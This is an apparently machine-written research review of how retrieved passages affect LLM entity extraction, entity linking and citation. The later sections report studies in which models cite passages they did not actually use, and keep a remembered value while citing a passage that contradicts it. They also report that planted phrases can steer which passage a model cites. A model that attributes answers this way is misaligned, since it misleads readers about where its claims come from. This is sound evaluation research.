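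Two studies of entity linking looked for the causes of errors. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) traced only 3 of 21 errors to the knowledge base and 12 to the model. In one of the 12, the model read "Tiger lost the US Open" and missed that "Tiger" indicates golf, not tennis. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) describes a system that sometimes chose a broader or narrower entity than the right one. The study attributes this to the model's own overly detailed explanations of the entity. A long snippet might have the same effect.

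### How many searches have to succeed?

Most controlled studies of noise use question answering. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, on 500 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question had 100 retrieved passages labelled as good or noise, and the researchers varied the mix of the two in the prompt.

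| Passages in the prompt | Exactly correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6 |
| One good | 43.2 or 47.0 |
| Five good | 61.0 |
| Three good, two noise | 51.4 |
| Three good, seven noise | 41.8 |
| One good, nine noise | 22.2 to 26.6 |
| Noise only | 8.0 |

From these figures we can estimate how often a search must succeed to be worth doing. Let *p* be the share of searches that return a good passage, *g* the score with a good passage, *b* the score with a bad one, and *c* the score without any. Searching breaks even when

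$$pg+(1-p)b=c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{c-b}{g-b}=\frac{23.6-8.0}{43.2-8.0}=0.44$$

By this estimate, about 44% of searches have to succeed for retrieval to break even. All three conditions use the same model, questions and scoring, but the comparison has weaknesses. Two parts of the experiment give different scores for one good passage, and using the score of 47.0 lowers the break-even point to 40%. Dai and colleagues also don't say how many passages the noise-only prompts contained. If there were several, one bad passage might do less damage. If the score after one bad passage were 15%, for example, the break-even point would be 30%.

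The formula also assumes that searches succeed equally often on questions the model can and can't answer unaided. In practice, searches probably succeed more often on well-known subjects, where the model needs less help. But then more of the failed searches are on questions the model would probably have got wrong anyway, so it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the break-even point.

Noise passages can cancel the benefit of a successful search. With nine noise passages around one good one, the best score was 26.6%, three points above the score without retrieval. If every search returned ten passages and failed searches left the model at 8.0%, 84% of searches would have to succeed for retrieval to match the score without it. With the good passage in the worst position, the score was 22.2%, so retrieval would lower the score even if every search succeeded.

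### Do newer models cope better?

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, ran a similar test on three models from 2025. For each question, they retrieved 20 documents from a large web collection. They used GPT-5 to sort these into relevant documents, which help to answer the question, and distracting ones, which are on a similar subject but don't help to answer it. They took random documents from the search results for another question.

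Yeh and Li report separate scores for questions that a model could answer without documents and questions that it could not. The next table combines the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, for 200 questions from the collection that Dai and colleagues used. It gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which applies the formula above to one relevant and one distracting document.

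| Model | No document | One relevant | One distracting | All 20 retrieved | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.5 | 72.5 | 4.9 | 74.4 | 79% |
| Llama 4 17B | 59.0 | 76.9 | 21.9 | 77.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 60.5 | 80.1 | 34.7 | 78.5 | 57% |

These figures are approximate, because the search may not have returned both kinds of document for every question. Still, when they receive only one document, the newer models need a higher success rate than Llama 2 did, because they know more without help and a bad document therefore reduces their accuracy more.

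The models do much better with a longer list of results. With all 20 documents, unfiltered, each model scored 16 to 18 points higher than with no retrieval. Yeh and Li conclude that developers can search more widely if they have a reasonable chance of finding at least one relevant document. For Llama 2, however, nine noise passages nearly cancelled the benefit of a good one.

Even relevant documents can lower accuracy on some tasks. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps, Gemma was right 77.5% of the time without documents and about 66% with one relevant document, so retrieving a single document would reduce its accuracy even if the search always found a relevant one. A relevant document in this test may cover only one of the steps, and the model may then decline to answer.

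These break-even rates do not apply directly to extraction. In named entity recognition, the model can still check a snippet against the input sentence, so a bad snippet should do less harm than in these tests. Relation completion has no such sentence, so the harm may be similar.

### Why related text misleads more than random text

An article on the Amazon River gives a model a specific reason to mislabel "Amazon" the company, which a random passage does not. *NOVA* (2026) sorts such misleading passages by what they share with the question. For "Who founded Amazon?", a passage might describe Amazon's delivery vans (same entity), say who founded Microsoft (same relation), or cover the history of online shopping (same theme). The most dangerous kind is a counterfactual passage, which gives a wrong answer to the question itself.

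Yeh and Li's results show why accuracy alone can hide this difference. The next table covers trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly without a document. The base model has only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Version and document | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
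| Base, random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The instruction-tuned model gave fewer correct answers with random documents than with distracting ones, but when it failed to answer correctly with random documents, it almost always declined to answer. Distracting documents led to about 40 times as many wrong answers. These refusals also cast doubt on Dai and colleagues' view that noise impairs the model's memory. Their scoring counts a refusal as a failure, so Llama 2 Chat may have known some of the answers and declined to give them.

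Models also seem to detect unrelated text more easily than distracting text. Yeh and Li examined the vectors that each layer of Llama 4 computes while processing the prompt. The vectors for random documents became distinguishable from the others by layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. The words of a passage are enough to show that it is on the wrong subject, but deciding whether a passage on the right subject supports an answer takes closer reading.

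In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of related and random text. They asked 270 questions about long documents such as financial reports and always included the document with the answer. They added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or taken from the distractors for other questions. Both kinds were 10 to 40 pages long, so length should account for little of the difference between their effects.

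| Model | Source only | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by three to four points more than random ones, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.016 for both sizes together). The other two models showed no consistent difference. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, and the two kinds of document still differed slightly in length. The losses are small given that four related documents more than tripled the length of the typical prompt. But the right document was always included, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a search returns only wrong documents.

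### A test in which accurate Wikipedia summaries lowered scores

A snippet can do harm even if it is accurate and about the right subject. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which they must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. At each step the model receives the names of the current and target pages, the pages visited so far and up to 50 links.

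In one experiment, the prompt included a Wikipedia summary of the current page. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

| Model | Easy, no summary | Easy, with summary | Medium, no summary | Medium, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 41.5 | 46.5 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.5 | 75.5 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5 | 82.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | 51.5 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
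| Llama 3 8B | 67.5 | 63.5 | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.0 | 41.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Ziomek and colleagues say the losses on easy games were up to 8%, but Llama 3 3B lost 20.5 points. Each run had 200 easy games, so changes of about five points, including the gains for Apertus and Gemma 3 12B, could be due to chance. Qwen's loss is hard to interpret because its score without summaries is 49.0 in this experiment but 22.5 in the main results.

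The summaries may have drawn the weaker models' attention to the current page and away from the target. In extraction, a long and accurate snippet about one name could similarly distract a small model from the other names in the sentence. The experiment tested summaries only on small and medium-sized open models, so it does not show whether they would hurt GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1, which played without them.

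### When the text, the snippet and the model's memory disagree

In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 presidential election. If a system extracts who held which office in the novel, the correct record is (Charles Lindbergh, position held, president), even though this contradicts both Wikipedia's article on Lindbergh and what a model has learned about American history.

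| Disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Text against snippet and memory | A novel in which Lindbergh becomes president |
| Text and snippet against memory | A news report and an updated article use a company's new name, but the model recalls the old one |
| Snippet against text and memory | A sentence is about Amazon the company, but the search returns the river |
| All three differ | An old report, the current article and the model's memory give different numbers of employees |

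The snippet in the third row describes something other than the company, so the facts don't actually conflict. A model that treats it as evidence about the company has made a linking error.

Researchers measure how often a model falls back on memory with the memorization ratio, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines as follows. They change a passage so that it contradicts the usual answer, then count how often the model gives the original answer (*o*) and how often it gives the substitute from the passage (*s*):

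$$M=\frac{o}{o+s}$$

If a model gives the original answer 30 times and the substitute 70 times, *M* is 30%. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), *M* rose from below 15% to at least 50% as models grew about a hundredfold. The largest model had 11 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current models.

Later studies disagree about whether models follow the passage or their memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that models almost always accept a false answer from a coherent paragraph. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) notes that larger models often default to what they have learned, depending on how coherent and reliable the passage seems. A study cited in the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) may reconcile these findings. It found that models readily followed a coherent passage when it was the only evidence, but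 favoured their memory when the prompt contained evidence on both sides.

This suggests that looking up Lindbergh could make the extraction worse. Without a snippet, the novel is the only evidence in the prompt. A Wikipedia article would add evidence that agrees with the model's memory, and the model might then drop the relation or change it to "aviator". No experiment described here tests this directly.

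Relation extractors already rely too much on familiar names. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) found that strong fine-tuned models lost 30% to 50% of their F1 when other names of the same type replaced the original ones. In a common test set, the names alone were often enough to predict the relation. A model can therefore score well by recalling facts, but it will fail when a document contains unexpected information about well-known people.

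Some tasks require a model to accept a new premise and combine it with facts it already knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested such questions in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*. Models generally struggled and often used only the facts they already knew. An extractor faces a similar problem when a novel moves a real company to an invented city. It has to accept the new location but still recognise the name as a company.

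### Which source should win?

The answer depends on what the record is supposed to describe.

| Task | Source that should usually win | Role of the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | Input text | Suggests a type when the text leaves it open |
| Entity linking | Input text | Describes the candidates |
| Relation extraction from a document | Input text | Helps to identify the entities |
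| Relation completion | Snippet, if it is about the right entity | Supplies the missing fact |
| Correcting a database | The more reliable source | Provides evidence to compare |

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) calls such a rule a conflict policy. In its example of summarising a news article, the policy treats the article as the only source of truth, even when outside knowledge contradicts it. An extractor working on a novel needs the same policy because its task is to record what the novel says.

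The policy also applies when a company report and Wikipedia give different founding years. The extractor should record the report's year and flag the disagreement, since either source could be wrong. A separate step can then decide which year goes into a database of facts.

Entity linking is harder, because Roth's Lindbergh has the real man's name and past but a different career after 1940. The project's guidelines have to specify whether to link him to the aviator's entry, because the novel and the article don't determine the answer.

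### Removing bad passages

A system can filter out passages that seem unhelpful, or rerank the search results and keep only the best few. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, tested reranking on an extraction task. Given a finding from a paper's abstract, a model had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body of the paper, then the statistics that support it. The distractors were other paragraphs of the same paper, often on the same topic. The table shows F1 averaged over four language models.

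| Text given to the model | Hypothesis | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Five retrieved paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Twenty retrieved paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Best five of 30 after reranking | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a retriever trained for the task | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Only the correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

For hypotheses, the best selection method closed about a third of the gap between the score with the full paper and the score with the correct paragraph. Reranking alone added four points to the five-paragraph score, while keeping 20 paragraphs added six. Even when given the correct paragraph, the models often extracted the statistics wrongly, so better retrieval can only partly fix those errors.

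Selection can also remove the paragraph the model needs. Koneru and colleagues found that the losses on statistical evidence came from papers where reranking or the new retriever dropped the correct paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.35 on this task with the full paper and 0.30 with the best selection.

An extractor that uses Wikipedia can tolerate more retrieval errors, because the input sentence is always in the prompt and only the background can be missing. Articles about namesakes will probably remain the hardest to filter out.

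### Changing how the prompt presents the sources

A prompt can put the input text and the snippet in separate labelled sections and tell the model to extract only from the first. *SI-FACT* (2025) has the closest measurement, using passages that contradicted what a model had learned. The model's answers followed the passage 57.3% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 59.1% with a prompt about using the passage, and 68.9% with a formatted version of that prompt.

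That test had one passage and no snippet, so clear formatting may help a model follow the novel over its memory, but it could also make the model rely more on a wrong snippet. A useful experiment would give a model both a passage and a snippet, change only the labels, and count the four errors separately.

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) tested prompts that present the text as someone's statement and ask what that person thinks. For relation extraction, the researchers put familiar names into sentences that express a different relation from the one the model would predict. Combining these prompts with worked examples of surprising facts was generally the most effective approach. For a novel, the equivalent would be to ask what the narrator says about Lindbergh.

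*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) describes another method, which replaces names with defined placeholders so that the model has to rely more on the sentence. With GPT-3.5, this lowered the memorization ratio in relation extraction by up to 17.6 points. The method suits relation extraction better than NER, because in NER the system hasn't yet found the names to replace.

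Such methods can lower accuracy when there is no conflict. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) tested several on Llama 3.1 8B with passages that contained the right answer. On one set of questions, accuracy was 95.2% with the ordinary prompt, 96% with an opinion prompt, 91.1% with a method called CAD and 81.4% with another called KRE. On a second set, KRE cut accuracy from 84% to 38.3% because the model refused to answer. In *SI-FACT*, by contrast, CAD raised the share of answers that followed the passage to 69.8%. A developer should test any such method on ordinary documents as well as surprising ones.

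The position of the snippet also matters for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Tang, Guo and Ni (2025, *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) moved five Wikipedia passages from the question prompt to the start of the model's reasoning, hoping the model would check them as it checks its own reasoning. The table gives average F1 on four question sets.

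| Model | No passages | Passages in the prompt | Only an instruction moved | Passages moved into the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |

For the two smaller models, moving the instruction on how to use the passages produced most of the gain. The largest model improved only when the passages were moved too. When every passage was correct, the new position made little difference to the larger models, so the method probably works by limiting the damage from bad passages. The method also shortened Qwen3-32B's output by about half on the two question sets Tang and colleagues checked. It requires control over the model's reasoning text, which developers usually have only with open models.

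### Requiring a quotation from the input

A prompt can require the model to copy each item exactly from the input and give its start and end character positions. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses such a prompt to extract entities, and the prompt also forbids inferences beyond the question. The paper does not measure whether these instructions reduce errors.

A program can check whether the copied words appear in the sentence, without another model call. In the Bezos example, it would reject the added name "Seattle". It would not catch the other three errors: the wrong type for "Amazon", the missing first name for "Bezos", and the omission of Bellevue.

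Checking that both names appear in the sentence is not enough to verify a relation. A snippet might lead the model to add (Jeff Bezos, lives in, Bellevue) when the sentence mentions both names but doesn't say he lives there. The system could also require a quotation for the relation, but a person or another program would still have to judge whether the quoted words support it. Strict matching also rejects some correct output. *Text2KGBench* notes that its check wrongly flagged "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" when the sentence had "NATO". Storing the exact words and the full name in separate fields avoids that problem.

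### A second pass without the snippet, and the option to decline

Running the extractor with and without the snippet would reveal any of the four errors that the snippet caused, because the two outputs would differ. But they would also differ when the snippet had corrected a mistake, as it did for "köpings is", so the system would still have to decide which output to keep.

Dong and colleagues' results show how difficult it can be to choose between the answers given with and without passages. With Qwen3-32B, when only one of the two was right, it was the answer without passages 63% of the time. Always choosing that answer would be the same as never searching. A second pass is more useful if a human reviewer examines the differences or a check compares them with the input text. No published test seems to have measured this for extraction.

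A second pass could also take over when the model declines to use a snippet. On Yeh and Li's trivia questions, Gemma was right about 7% of the time with one distracting document. If the system returned to the answer without a document whenever Gemma declined, the figure would rise to about 53%:

$$\frac{150\times(8.5\%+61.8\%)+50\times0.7\%}{200}=53\%$$

Gemma could answer 150 of the questions unaided and could not answer the other 50. The result is still below the 75% it achieved without documents, because distracting documents also led it to give wrong answers without refusing, and these would not trigger the fallback. The fallback would also remove refusals on questions that Gemma couldn't answer correctly unaided.

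An extraction model must also return nothing when the text contains nothing to extract. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B did very poorly on passages from legal documents that lacked the requested items. The researchers also found that flagging any output with a low-probability token did not, alone, reliably catch the errors.

Retrieval makes confidence an even less reliable guide to accuracy. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate systems were usually more certain, but that this did not hold when the retrieved passages were irrelevant. It also found that retrieving more passages can increase confident errors. A confidence threshold chosen on inputs with relevant passages may therefore let through too many errors when the search returns irrelevant ones.

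### Training with bad passages

Training can teach a model either to follow a passage over its memory or to ignore a bad passage. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* treats these as separate goals, since the first is useful when the passage is accurate and the second when it is misleading. An extractor needs both at once because it should follow the input text but use the snippet with caution.

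*SI-FACT* trains a model to follow the passage by contrasting answers that follow it with answers that do not. This raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 57.3% to 76.0%, about seven points more than the formatted prompt. But Yamin and colleagues found that similar training, simple fine-tuning on counterfactual questions, often damaged the knowledge a model had already stored. Training a model to follow the passage could also make it easier to mislead if it treats the snippet as a passage to follow.

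For the second goal, garNER provides indirect evidence from extraction. Its models trained with mostly irrelevant summaries did about as well as those trained on plain sentences, so they had apparently learned to give most summaries little weight. To measure the effect of this training, researchers would need to give the same noisy summaries to a model trained only with correct ones.

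## Does naming the source show that an extracted fact is supported?

A system that fills in the triple (Jeff Bezos, educated at, Princeton University) may attach the label "Wikipedia: Jeff Bezos". A reader could take this label to mean any of four things. The table shows how each can be true while the next is false.

| What the label may mean | A case where this holds but the next does not |
|---|---|
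| Origin: the snippet came from that article | The snippet is a paragraph about Bezos's space company and does not mention a university |
| Support: the snippet states or entails the triple | The snippet names Princeton, but the model recalled the university from training and then attached the article |
| Use: the model took the fact from the snippet | Someone had changed Princeton to Yale in the article, and the model copied Yale |
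| Truth: the fact is correct | – |

Origin is the easiest of these to guarantee, because the program that fetches a page can record its title. If the model writes the label itself, it may name the wrong source. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models. For GPT-4o, 7% of the cited pages were missing from the log of pages it had read. The log may have been incomplete, or the model may have cited those pages from memory.

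In named-entity recognition (NER), a checker has to use the cited page to confirm the entity's type, and the sentence containing the name to confirm that the page is about the right entity. For example, if a system labels "Amazon" in "The boat went up the Amazon" as an organisation and cites the article on the company, a check against that article alone would accept the wrong label.

### How researchers measure support

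Under the usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", a statement is supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it follows from the source. *HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) applied this standard to answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages. Annotators accepted a sentence only if the cited passages fully supported it, and accepted an answer only if every sentence passed. They accepted 73% of 754 answers in one part of the data and 71% of 1,157 in the other. People had already judged all the passages relevant, so good retrieval did not guarantee that the answers were supported.

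Judging whether a source supports an extracted fact can be harder for a record than for prose. One accepted answer called Octavia Butler's novel *Patternmaster* the first instalment of a series. The cited passage described it as the first novel in the series but the last in the story's chronology. A reader can work out what the answer means, but an extractor that fills in a "position in series" field has to choose one order.

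Citation recall and citation precision summarise such judgments. Recall is high when citations fully back every statement, and precision is high when every citation supports its statement (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*). In the next example, a system returns four triples and cites two snippets, A from the Amazon article and B from the Bezos article.

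| Triple | Snippets cited | Snippets that support it |
|---|---|---|
| (Amazon, founded by, Jeff Bezos) | A, B | A, B |
| (Amazon, founded in, Bellevue) | A | A |
| (Jeff Bezos, educated at, Princeton University) | B | None |
| (Amazon, industry, retail) | None | None |

Citations support two of the four triples, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their triple, so precision is 75%. A system can raise precision by citing only when support is obvious, but this lowers recall.

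### Entailment models as judges

Kamalloo and colleagues found that judging support took three to five times as long as judging whether an answer was informative. Many benchmarks therefore use an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. For *n* statements *S* with references *R*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, calculate recall as

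$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(R_i,S_i)$$

Here *φ* is 1 if the model classifies the reference as entailing the statement and 0 otherwise. A statement with no reference counts as 0.

The average can look right even if the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose that citations really support 72% of statements, and that the judge accepts 90% of the supported statements and 20% of the others. The measured rate is

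$$0.72\times0.90+0.28\times0.20=0.704$$

This is close to the true 72%, but about 24% of the statements the judge rejects are supported, and 8% of those it accepts are unsupported. These error rates are invented. A developer would have to measure the real ones by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the system's own output.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show one way a judge can fail. They changed dates and other numbers in retrieved passages and asked models the same questions again. Sometimes a model repeated the original value and cited a passage that now contained a different one. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 35 answers, and none of the cited passages contained the original value. When the model gave the new value with a citation, the cited passage contained it 96.5% of the time.

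An entailment model should therefore have separated the two groups easily, but it performed close to chance and gave the unsupported statements a higher average score (0.329 against 0.214). Three other entailment models did no better. These models seem to have missed a changed number in an otherwise matching passage. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that a language model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, but that cannot be the reason here because the edits had removed the agreement.

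This matters for extraction because a triple often depends on a single name or number. Searching the cited passage for that value would have caught all 35 cases. The search would still accept a passage that mentions Princeton for another reason, so the entailment model or a person has to check the relation.

### From early benchmarks to recent systems

Researchers proposed the "identified sources" standard in 2021, and several benchmarks for cited answers followed in 2023. Li and colleagues' survey cites a study in which references fully supported only 51.5% of the content from four generative search engines. In another study it cites, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested were real. Most of the benchmarks judge whole sentences. BioKaLMA, the closest to extraction, covers biographies and judges citations for individual entities.

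Later systems do better at citing a passage that contains the stated value. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters cited such a passage in 85.7% to 99.5% of the answers that followed the passages. This test is easier than checking whether the cited sources fully support a sentence, so the figures do not show how much citation has improved since 2023.

Strauss and colleagues found that commercial systems from spring 2025 often gave no usable citation. Gemini provided none in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar read a median of ten pages per query and cited five. The researchers did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers, and newer versions may cite differently.

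### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and also faithful if the document helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. Two processes could produce this same output. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation.

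Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a statement unless the model derived the statement from it. That seems too strong for a single fact. If the article names Princeton, a reader can find that evidence there no matter how the model reached its answer.

Whether the model used the cited source matters more when nobody checks each record. If the model copies from the article, a correction to the article will reach the database the next time the system runs, but if it relies on memory, the old value may remain. Use of the source also matters when retrieved passages disagree, because a model that starts from a remembered answer may cite only the passage that matches it.

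### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, chooses citations by matching words. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but had not been cited before.

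Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and, as a control, subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the added words. In one example, the model correctly cited the article on Heath Ledger for who played the Joker, but switched to a summary of a Batman cartoon after they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to that summary. Adding the words led the model to cite relevant passages it had not cited before in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on web text.

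The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages for that reason, so the model cited them 100% of the time without the added words. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming if there were no control.

Wallat and colleagues' 57% is so much higher partly because they counted only answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Even if none of the other answers cited the altered passage, the overall rate would still be 36% to 40%. The model and the way of choosing phrases also differed. The missing control does not explain the difference, because the control rate is almost exactly zero for relevant passages that the model has not cited.

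Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on web text.

These results show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage did contain the added words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions by citing that one.

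### Changing a fact in the passage

Abbas and colleagues test memory more directly by changing a number, usually a year, throughout the passages, including the titles. As in the memorization ratio, an answer that keeps the original value counts as coming from memory. For example, when the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of those passages. In another case, it followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

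With changes of 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

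The size of the change affects the result:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date shows good judgment, so the smallest change to the date is probably the fairest test. Even a small change makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, which is rare in ordinary use because most cited passages agree with what the model remembers. The test measures how often the model answers from memory when the two conflict. The share of ordinary answers that come from memory could be much higher.

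In the first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues left the original year in some titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", where a model could read it. Correcting this cut the measured rates by between about a third and 85%.

In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B produced a more useful answer, which gave the edited value, then the value learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. An extractor that allows only one value per field would lose this warning.

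### Can a program detect answers from memory?

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting, without editing the passages, when a model has answered from memory. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and measures the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages.

| Evidence used | Average AUROC |
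|---|---|
| Change in the model's prediction of the disputed value when it receives the passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing passages one at a time | 0.61 |
| Entailment between passage and statement | 0.51 |

The best method is still not reliable enough to flag individual answers. At most 45% of its flags were right. If missing an answer from memory costs *c* times as much as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds

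$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the threshold is 50%. If a miss counts three times as much, the threshold falls to 25%, but even then the best flagging policy reduced the weighted total of errors by less than 8% for five of the six models.

The method mainly detects whether a model can produce a value without the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for the original value in 220 cases, but when given the edited passage, it gave that passage's value in 191 of them. Among these 220 cases, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

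### Reading the source from a model's internal states

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for the source of its answer. They built a dataset, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For each model, they tested whether it could name an entity without seeing the passage. They removed the entity from the passage if the model could name it, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left it in for the model to read. The model then completed a sentence such as "The town is called ...".

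While the model answers, each of its layers produces a vector *h*. Brink and colleagues combined these vectors and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability *p* that the answer came from memory:

$$\bar h=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell h_\ell,\qquad p=\sigma(w^{\top}\bar h+b)$$

The probe learns the layer weights *α*, the vector *w* and the constant *b* during training, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its macro-F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the entity's name. Without further training, it was 92% to more than 99% accurate on two sets of questions.

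Some of this accuracy may come from easier clues. A classifier that read only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, because well-known entities tend to appear in different kinds of text from obscure ones. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.72. The score of a more complex probe fell to 0.54, close to chance.

AttriWiki's main limitation is that it makes only one source available at a time, but a citation is hardest to interpret when the model knows the fact and the passage also states it. In those cases, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. This suggests that the probe detects more than whether the model knows a fact, but the true source of those answers is unknown, so the 87% does not measure accuracy.

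Abbas and colleagues found that the model's output probabilities, measured with the passages present, were no better than chance at identifying the source. Brink and colleagues' probe reads internal vectors, which may contain information that the probabilities do not. Running the probe on the edited passages would show whether they do. To use the probe, a developer needs access to the model's internal states and has to train a separate probe for each model.

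### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B add a citation. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a component computes, from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening citation bracket to a full stop:

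$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{preference after copying}-\text{preference with the irrelevant document}}{\text{preference with the relevant document}-\text{preference with the irrelevant document}}$$

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a copy that raises it from −2 to 1 scores 0.5 because it restores half the difference.

Many components of the model affected whether it gave a citation. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers linked it to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question could switch the citation on or off, even though the wording stayed the same. Replacing the output of one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the preference for citing.

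The researchers could also control citations. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On questions that needed several documents, strengthening components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right set of documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

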